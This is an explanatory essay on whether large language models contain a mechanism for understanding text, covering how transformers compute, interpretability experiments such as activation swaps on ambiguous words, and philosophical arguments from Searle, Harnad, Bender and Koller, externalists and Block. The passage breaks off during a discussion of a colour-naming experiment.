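# Do large language models have any disclosed mechanism for understanding the text they generate?

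## What is being asked, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their fluency has prolonged an old argument about whether a machine that writes sensible sentences understands them. One way to settle it would be to look inside the machine for a part that understands.

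No developer has published a model design that includes a part dedicated to understanding text. The known designs consist of general-purpose components that look up lists of numbers, mix them and multiply them. Developers write only these components, and training determines what they end up doing, so the open question is whether training produces an internal mechanism for understanding. "Understanding" here means semantic understanding, which is a grasp of what text means and of how the things it describes are connected, as opposed to skill with word patterns alone. That definition is loose, and philosophers disagree about how to tighten it. "Mechanism" means an organised set of parts and operations inside a model that causes a given behaviour.

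### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all well-known LLMs are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The easiest way to see how one works is to follow a sentence through it. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses a short story in which a woman named Maya visits a bank for cash, drives to a village by the river, and ends the day "sitting on the grassy bank". The network has to use arithmetic to distinguish the second "bank" from the first, which a human reader does easily.

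First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one an identifying number. Common words usually get their own token. Longer words may be split at points that don't match their meaningful parts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291.

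In the next step, called embedding, the network replaces each token's number with a vector, a long list of numbers from a lookup table. The table has one row per token (50,257 rows in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019), so "bank" starts from the same vector whether the text is about cash or water. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes the single vector for an ambiguous word as a weighted average of several hypothetical vectors, one per sense, with more weight on the more common senses.

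From here on, each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. The embedding is the first entry, and every layer reads the list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the attention module and MLP is the multilayer perceptron. Each module only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier modules. GPT-2 Small has 12 such layers, and larger models have many more.

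Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses trained weights to turn the stream at every position into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update "bank", a head multiplies the query at "bank" with the key at each available position to get one score per position. It divides the scores by the square root of the vectors' length, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one. In an invented example that ignores the other words, scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "river", "grassy" and "she" would give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the stream at "bank", which now carries information from "river".

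In the models behind today's chatbots, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "river" has to come before "bank" to affect it.

The multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a function that suppresses some of the values, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. The formula is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the original vector, σ is the suppressing function, and the Ws and bs are numbers learned in training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two roles for this step: combining what attention has brought in, and adding associated information stored in the weights. If attention has carried "Golden Gate" to the position of "bridge", the multilayer perceptron can join the two and add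 "San Francisco". Newer models alter the components but keep the same overall structure. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses a mixture-of-experts version of the multilayer perceptron.

Liu and Han measured how GPT-2 Small's representation of "bank" changes from layer to layer. They used a statistical method, independent component analysis, to find directions along which the model's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) behave unusually, and they labelled those directions by hand after checking which texts activated them. At the embedding, all four uses of "bank" in their story had identical representations, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". A few layers later, the representations differed. The grassy bank gained directions labelled "Water" and "Town, Village", and by the last layers "Crouch, Sit" and "Area, Field". The cash bank gained "Financial" and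 "Investment".

The fourth "bank" is the most instructive. The story ends with "then a bank of earth holding the river in place", and at that "bank" the model's activations still leaned towards the financial meaning. This is because the model had not yet read "of earth", and the words just before were about counters, accounts and vaults. The grassy bank did not produce a clean "riverbank" signal either, since "Financial" stayed among its five strongest directions in some of the middle layers. The labels for these directions are human judgements, but they held up reasonably well. When a second expert tested 127 high-confidence labels from a random sample across three models, 121 passed and the other six passed in part.

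After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) reports some of these probabilities for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. After "The hot dog was", the most likely next tokens were "too" (8.8%), "more" (8.0%) and "cooked" (6.3%). After "The cold dog was", the fragment "sh", the start of "shivering", had a probability of 44.7%. A program picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Always picking the most likely token gave "too spicy for the child" after the hot dog prompt and "shivering in the snow" after the cold dog prompt. A chatbot produces a long answer by repeating this loop, one token at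 a time.

The final table can also convert activations from the middle of the network into tokens, which gives researchers an easy way to interpret them. Tuomi took Phi-2's activations at "bank" in "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was", subtracted one from the other and converted the difference into tokens. One side of the difference gave "slopes" and "erosion", and the other gave "doors" and "branch". Tuomi picked these striking examples from several hundred readings, but they agree with what Liu and Han found using a different method and model.

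### What people write and what training sets

In the process described above, people chose the design, which consists of the number of layers, the rule for attention, and the order of the additions. Training determined the weights, which are the numbers in the lookup table and in all the matrices. The design fits on a few pages and would also run with random weights, but it would produce gibberish. With the same design, a model that can continue a story about a river differs from one that can't only in its weights.

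Training starts with random weights and a large amount of text. The model gets a passage, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and receives a penalty based on the probability it gave the token that came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 3.0 for a token rated at 5% and about 0.7 for one rated at 50%. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers can use so much text because the next token is already there, so nobody has to label it.

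After this stage, the network continues documents. Developers train it further to make an assistant, and Keller and Eisenmann describe three common ways to do this. Instruction tuning uses specially formatted examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of output they prefer more likely. Reasoning training improves the model's problem-solving by teaching it to produce intermediate tokens before the answer. All three methods change the weights without adding a module for understanding.

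The goal of predicting the next token does not determine whether the trained model does something shallow or understands the text. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The training penalty depends only on the probabilities the network produces, not on how it computes them. Counting word sequences lowers the penalty, and so would an internal record of who is standing where in the story, if the weights could produce one. Sceptics may be right that the model does only something shallow, but they need evidence about the trained network to show it. So do enthusiasts who argue that prediction this good *must* require understanding.

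Experiments on repeated training runs partly support this. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three tiny transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a simple random process. The networks had the same design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their final weights bore almost no resemblance to one another. However, each network used only three of its 64 available dimensions for the task, and after a change of coordinates, the activity in those dimensions matched almost perfectly across the networks (average correlations near 0.99). The goal and design therefore leave many details open, but may still lead different networks towards a common solution. It is unclear how far this extends from toy problems to language as a whole, although Schiffman also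 found a shared direction for singular and plural in six real language models.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

Behavioural evidence comes from what a model outputs for given inputs. Mechanistic evidence comes from the computations inside the model that produce those outputs.

Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with food and "The cold dog was" with shivering, which is behavioural evidence that it handles the phrase correctly. Tuomi then tested the model's internal workings with an intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. He replaced the activations at "dog" in the hot-dog sentence with those from the cold-dog sentence. At layer 2, this removed the food reading, and the hot dog was now "panting heavily". At layer 20, the same replacement barely mattered ("too spicy for the little girl"), because attention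 had by then carried the information forward to "was". Replacing the activations at "was" had little effect in early layers but disrupted the food reading in late ones. This is one pair of prompts in one small model, but it shows where the meaning of the phrase forms and how it moves through the model, which no list of outputs could reveal.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, ran a similar experiment on a large scale, with up to 167 pairs of unrelated meanings in three models of very different sizes. The activations for the two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers. Swapping late-layer activations between two sentences transferred about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens. This is expected because the scores come almost directly from those activations. Swapping middle-layer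 activations still transferred 66% to 79%, which is more informative. Some of the sentence pairs, however, put the clue to the meaning after the ambiguous word, where the model cannot use it yet, so part of the measured distance between senses must come from other differences in wording.

Behaviour can also reveal nothing about mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with internal loops and one without, whose outputs are identical at the moment they are read. No number of input-output tests at that moment can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He and colleagues found a milder version of this in real language models. In two training runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, one carried the answer to a task in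 a single attention head and the other needed five. Their accuracies were 99% and 97%, so anyone testing only the answers would have judged them the same.

### Three meanings of "disclosed"

A "disclosed" mechanism can mean one that the developer published, one that researchers discovered, or one that outsiders can check. People who disagree about whether LLMs have a disclosed mechanism for understanding are sometimes using "disclosed" in different senses.

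If "disclosed" means published by the developer, large language models have no disclosed mechanism for understanding the text they generate. The published designs describe only embeddings, attention and multilayer perceptrons. Some leading models have no published design; Beckmann and Queloz list the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5 as undisclosed.

Researchers have discovered what may be pieces of a mechanism for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the best-known example, a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something. This one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, languages and even images. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature formed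 during training without anyone at Anthropic programming it, presumably because telling that bridge from others helps with predicting text. Whether having such a feature amounts to understanding anything about bridges depends on what one takes understanding to require.

Under the third meaning, open to outside checking, the answer depends on the model. Liu and Han released their fitted directions, labels and code, and anyone can download GPT-2's weights, so a doubtful reader can rerun the riverbank story and change the words. For the Golden Gate feature, Anthropic let the public chat with the altered model for a while, so outsiders could see its behaviour but had no weights or activations in which to look for the feature. As Barez and colleagues point out, testing a claim about mechanism requires access to a model's activations and the ability to intervene on them, which users of a closed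 model often lack. Open weights don't guarantee an explanation either, because a developer can publish all of a model's billions of weights without anyone, including the developer, knowing what most of them do.

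## Can a system trained only on text understand it?

Some philosophers and linguists think that nothing a network learns from text alone could amount to understanding, however intricate it is, so they see no point in looking for understanding inside a language model. Their opponents answer that text carries more information than it seems to, or that meaning requires less than people suppose. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, conducted shortly before ChatGPT came out. The survey asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

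"Understanding" still means semantic understanding here, but many of the arguments address the narrower questions of whether a model's words mean anything or refer to particular things in the world. Someone can refer to a thing while understanding almost nothing about it, as a schoolchild can with quarks. The sceptical arguments mostly rely on a single fact that developers have disclosed, that the models learn by predicting text.

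### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known of these arguments in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols by their shape according to rules. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

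The story carries over to language models easily. The weights take the place of the rulebook, and a man with a pencil could in principle do all the multiplications himself. (GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, so at ten seconds a multiplication each token would take him about forty years.)

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't repair the argument, because the man's failure to notice any understanding is evidence about the man, and Searle's opponents never claimed that the man understood Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.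 The systems reply blocks Searle's proof, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands anything.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that shuffling symbols in a closed room is not enough for understanding. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle replied that some of the characters reaching the man might come from a camera, and some of those he sends out might drive motors, without his knowing it. He would have more symbols to shuffle but would understand no more than before. This answer also assumes that if the man does not understand, the system does not either.

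Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle never explains what understanding is. This makes his argument hard to refute, but also hard to use. It leads to the same conclusion about a giant table of canned replies as about a program that tracks who did what to whom, but most people who ask whether a model understands want to know which of the two it resembles.

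### The Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything by themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never connects any of them to actual things, such as a horse or a teacup.

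Harnad was criticizing the AI of his day, which applied hand-written rules to discrete symbols, and he thought the problem could be solved. He proposed tying the symbols to two kinds of sensory representation, both supplied by neural networks: copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another.

Language models trained only on text are neural networks, but they have no senses. Their vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, since words with similar uses get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the difficulty still arises, because a vector's closeness to other vectors does not connect any of them to the world. They also think Harnad's own solution fails for a similar reason, because it links words to sensory representations without explaining what makes *those* represent anything.

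A training corpus can teach far more than a dictionary, though, because it shows each word used in thousands of sentences instead of defining it in one short entry. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites research that aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, with no advance information about which words matched. It also cites evidence that a model trained on text recovers much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours lie close together, and that a few examples are then enough to match its colour words to real colours. This suggests that text can supply most of the structure of word meanings, and lacks only a small number of links between words and the things they refer to. A defender of Harnad can fairly reply that the whole problem was how words get those links.

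### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models directly. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation, a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand is to get from e to i. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

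1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only form.
3. Nobody can learn a connection by studying only one end of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen an island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus gets by with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar-sounding messages. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, the octopus has no idea what to say. GPT-2 replied "You're not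 going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A sceptic can reasonably explain this by pointing out that the internet contains far more text about bears than the two islanders' chat does. But Bender and Koller cannot easily accept that explanation, because they insist that the *amount* of text is irrelevant. If more text fixes the failure, then the octopus was short of data. This does not affect their other test, in which an octopus shown a row of real objects could not pick out the coconut, but that tests perception at least as much as understanding.

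The claim that training data contains only form has weakened even more. Bender and Koller apply their argument only to systems trained purely to predict strings. They allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that marks, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and they treat computer code that includes tests of its own outputs as partial grounding. Today's assistants are also trained on human judgements of their answers, so the argument as written applies to the raw text predictor but not to the finished chatbot. Bender and Koller could still say that a little extra training teaches a model only a little meaning.

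Human thought about the world produced the text a language model learns from, so a good enough learner might work backwards from text to some of the structure of that thought. Piantadosi and Hill point out that scientists do something similar. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Bender and Koller argue, however, that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner without grounding can also acquire a general procedure that works on sentences it has never seen.

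They also point out that children don't learn a language by overhearing it. Dutch children who watch German television, for example, don't pick up German from it. This is good evidence about how people learn, but people hear relatively few sentences and are interested in other people's faces, so it doesn't show that every learner has to learn that way.

Perhaps the most revealing case Bender and Koller discuss is that of systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They grant that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Because their argument can accommodate this apparent counterexample, it depends more on a definition of meaning than on a prediction about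 what machines will fail to do.

The sceptical view's slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The phrase describes a system that stitches together pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. This is a fair description of the training goal, but it is a guess about what happens inside the trained network. Piantadosi and Hill reply that language models, unlike parrots or autocomplete, have rich internal states whose structure causes their output.

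### A theorem about learning from text

How much could an ideal learner with unlimited text work out? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into mathematics. They started from the tests that programmers write into their code. A line such as "assert x == 3" checks that x equals 3, and since programmers want their checks to pass, such lines reveal which expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner with a perfect version of this clue, an oracle that correctly answers any question about whether two expressions are equal in a given context:

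ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

Here e and e′ are expressions, κ is the surrounding text, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ. The learner turns each expression into a representation. It counts as understanding the language, or "emulating" it, if a second program that cannot consult the oracle can always determine from the two representations and κ whether the expressions have the same value in κ.

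This is possible for "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can appear, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order, queries the oracle about whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. That match's position in the list becomes the expression's representation. "2+2" and "4" get the same number, so the second program only has to compare numbers. This procedure captures every equality in the language, even though the learner is given no definition of a number.

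The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny languages based on Python. In each language, the symbol M stands for a secret number m, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M, and the learner must determine when this check has the same value as "True". If m is infinite, the oracle answers "same" for every n. The learner has to stop asking eventually, say after n = 1,000. It would have received the same answers if m were 1,001, so it builds the same representations in both cases. But at n = 1,001 the check is true if m is infinite and false if m is 1,001, so the learner must get one of the two languages wrong. If it asks more questions before stopping, the same problem occurs at a larger n.

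The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be right in every case over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for numbers up to a thousand. People with finite experience cannot tell an infinite quantity from an enormous one by checking cases either, but nobody concludes that they don't understand "less than". The model also makes values depend only on surrounding text and not on the world, so it cannot represent a word like "that", which can refer to whatever the speaker is pointing at.

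Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code. They leave open whether their result would hold under a definition that tolerates some errors, or if images provided extra clues. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that text always contains enough information for flawless understanding. It does not settle whether text contains enough to understand English about as well as people do.

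### Does a sentence need someone who means it?

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that the text language models produce has no literal meaning. In their view, words have literal meaning only when whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start their case for needing intentions with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone else can see the cricket bat and could interpret her sentence as true, so what she meant seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language,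 and "boot" already means different things in Canada and Britain. Something has to tie a particular use to a particular set of conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do that.

These attitudes need not be conscious. On their account, an implicit belief is a system of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a link from such representations to behaviour. This standard is modest, but they think language models fail it.

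Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector for either meaning, so nothing inside it could settle which is meant. The vector is the same only in the lookup table at the bottom of a transformer. A few layers up it varies with the meaning, as Liu and Han's "bank" example showed, and the swaps by Scott and colleagues showed that such differences affect what a model predicts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that tokenizers split words without regard to meaning. But a network can reassemble the pieces later, so the splits are little evidence of what it ends up representing.

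Their stronger argument is that the same kind of network can train on proteins or brain scans. Nothing in the arithmetic marks its numbers as being about language, and any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. They add a thought experiment in which people spoke English*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and wrote exactly the same texts. Training would have produced the same weights, so they conclude that the weights cannot be responding to meaning. This scenario may not be possible. People write "the kettle boiled over" partly because of what kettles do, and speakers whose words meant something else would presumably have written different things. But small differences in meaning could leave the text unchanged, and in those cases the argument holds.

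Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the output, and that the "ersatz meaning" readers supply often leads them to true beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves what the writer meant, but they argue that a language model produces new sentences that nobody meant.

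### Three ways text might supply meaning

The positive accounts each drop a different assumption of the sceptics. Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends on reference. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from a set of familiar objects, since we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, are bigger than a house, or consist of a smell that intelligent ants detect. All of these share a role, since you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, so a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp".

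Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they don't claim that models have all of meaning. The octopus does lack something, such as what coconuts look like. But meaning comes in degrees, and people had a concept of water before anyone knew about H₂O, though a poorer one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations alone don't determine what a system is about. The rules for the word "and" have the same structure as an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on, yet the circuit doesn't refer to anything. The objection is serious for a single logical word, but a web of many thousands of concepts has far fewer plausible rival interpretations, since whatever plays the role of "stamp" has to fit with letters, payment, tongues and queues. More than one interpretation could still fit, so anyone who thinks structure alone fixes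 reference has to explain what singles out the right one.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, keep the link between meaning and reference but argue that reference is easy to achieve. In their example, ants crawling in sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who has just read this sentence in a bad article, texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. His word still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

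This is externalism, a view that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made prominent in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about "water", but their words referred to different substances. If reference works like this, a language model's lack of contact with the world is no longer a special problem. The words in its training text already had histories that link them to things, so the text was more than mere form.

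It remains an open question whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this requirement as an objection. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be minimal, since small children have it, and they leave open whether models do. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever drop the requirement and let a system's term refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it absorbed in training. This avoids arguments about machine intentions but has trouble with names that many people share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if Muhammad Ali is the main source of a model's information on "Muhammad", then a chatbot telling some other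 Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

Even if externalists are right about reference, they have not shown that models understand anything. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so the ability to refer is little evidence of understanding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than history. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which connect a representation to things in the world, to sensory representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem. It requires an internal state to carry information about something and to have the function of carrying that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping it helped earlier animals survive, and an internal state can likewise acquire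 a function if training kept it for the information it carries. A state with this function can be wrong about what it is supposed to track, and the possibility of error is necessary for any representation.

Text gives models the information indirectly, through the people who wrote it. The function is harder for models to acquire, because the basic training goal rewards predicting the next token, which seems to concern only language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can provide it. If the human judges in that training prefer more factual answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, so the standard of success lies outside language. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes provide the function by itself, since keeping track of a situation is often an easier way to predict descriptions of it than memorising them. Their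 main example is a small network trained on the moves of a board game, which came to represent the board. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops the related idea that people's use of words to refer leaves traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations.

The argument from later training has a gap, however, because judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If they share a misconception, training favours the answer that repeats it, so one could say that the resulting states have the function of tracking approval rather than accuracy. Approval matches accuracy when the judges check their facts, so grounding depends on how carefully a company ran its training.

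Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but no one thinks the cells understand edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) criticises Coelho Mollo and Millière for assuming that questions about understanding are irrelevant to grounding. But separating grounding and understanding seems wise, since people often conflate them in this debate.

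### Adding pictures and robots

Many leading chatbots are no longer trained only on text. By 2023, GPT-4 had been trained on images as well as text, and some robots run on models trained on physical actions. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning to the extent that it shows what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill expect it to enrich concepts that already have some meaning. Searle would still deny that these systems understand, because pixels and motor commands would be more symbols for the man in his Chinese room to manipulate.

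Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Their test is whether success in the world shapes a model's weights. CLIP, a model from 2021, learns to match photographs with captions. This training links image vectors to text vectors but rewards nothing beyond a correct match. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but its weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words are about. By contrast, RT-2's training adjusts the weights to produce robot actions that achieve a goal.

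They may judge CLIP too harshly. A caption fits a photograph because of what was in front of the camera, so training a model to match the two seems to tie it to the world about as closely as training it to please human judges. But they are right that giving a model images settles little by itself, because it also matters what the network learned to do with them.

### What a discovery inside a model could change

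Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case that helps sort these arguments. An untrained model's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained chatbot, so the two models give the same answers and perform the same internal steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model has grounded states, because only it has a history. If a theory allows different conclusions about two identical networks, inspecting them cannot settle the matter.

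Experiments on a network cannot test externalism. Models trained on Earth and on Twin Earth before the discovery of chemistry could be identical, and "water" would still refer to different liquids in their outputs. Searle's argument cannot be tested this way either, because it applies equally to every program, so no feature or circuit could count for or against it. Nor can experiments settle whether to define meaning as a link to communicative intent, or whether words need a speaker who means them, because those are questions about language and about how we want to use the word "meaning". Experiments cannot refute Merrill and colleagues' theorem, which is mathematics, but how closely a real model resembles the learner in the theorem is a factual question.

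The sceptics' claims about what models lack are much easier to test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models have no internal units that correspond to things and guide what the model writes. Researchers can look for such units and test them by intervention. Bender and Koller say that training on form yields only a weak reflection of meaning, and researchers can measure how weak it is. Piantadosi and Hill's view depends most on the evidence, because they hold that meaning consists in how internal states relate to one another, and neither a model's design nor its training data can show whether it has the right relations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick similarly holds that researchers should settle whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide by studying their representations, and not by thought experiment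 alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires two kinds of evidence. The first is experimental, since experiments can show that an internal state carries information about the world and that the model uses it. The second is evidence about training, because whether the state has the *function* of carrying that information depends on what training rewarded, including what the company told its human judges to prefer. For a closed commercial model, only the developer has a full record of what training rewarded.

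## What would a mechanism have to do to count as understanding?

Recognising a mechanism for understanding inside a model requires some idea of what the mechanism would have to do. "Understanding" still means semantic understanding. "Disclosed" means discovered by researchers, because the tests that philosophers propose apply to a trained network rather than a developer's published design.

Whether a machine understands people depends on how it works inside, not only on whether it responds sensibly to anything they say. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but the argument also applies to understanding.

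### A machine with every answer written down

Block imagines programmers with a very large grant who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person types a third sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. If the programmers choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine chats as sensibly as she would, whatever anyone asks it. Block still thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies and the machine only looks them up.

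The list could never exist in practice. Block's rough estimate is that it would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a counterexample only has to be possible in principle. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which the programmers have made every reply sensible.

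Block would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently, so he doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. He concludes only that at least one kind of inner process, pure retrieval, rules intelligence out. He thinks intelligence requires a process with a certain "richness", perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more.

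No language model could store Block's list, but on one reading of the phrase "stochastic parrots", models do something similar on a smaller scale with patterns from their training text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this can't fully explain what models do. A lookup table returns only what was put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman cites an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colours, so that the codes had new names but the relations between colours stayed the same. Such pairs are unlikely to occur in any training text, yet the model scored 36%. With names shuffled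 at random, it scored 13%.

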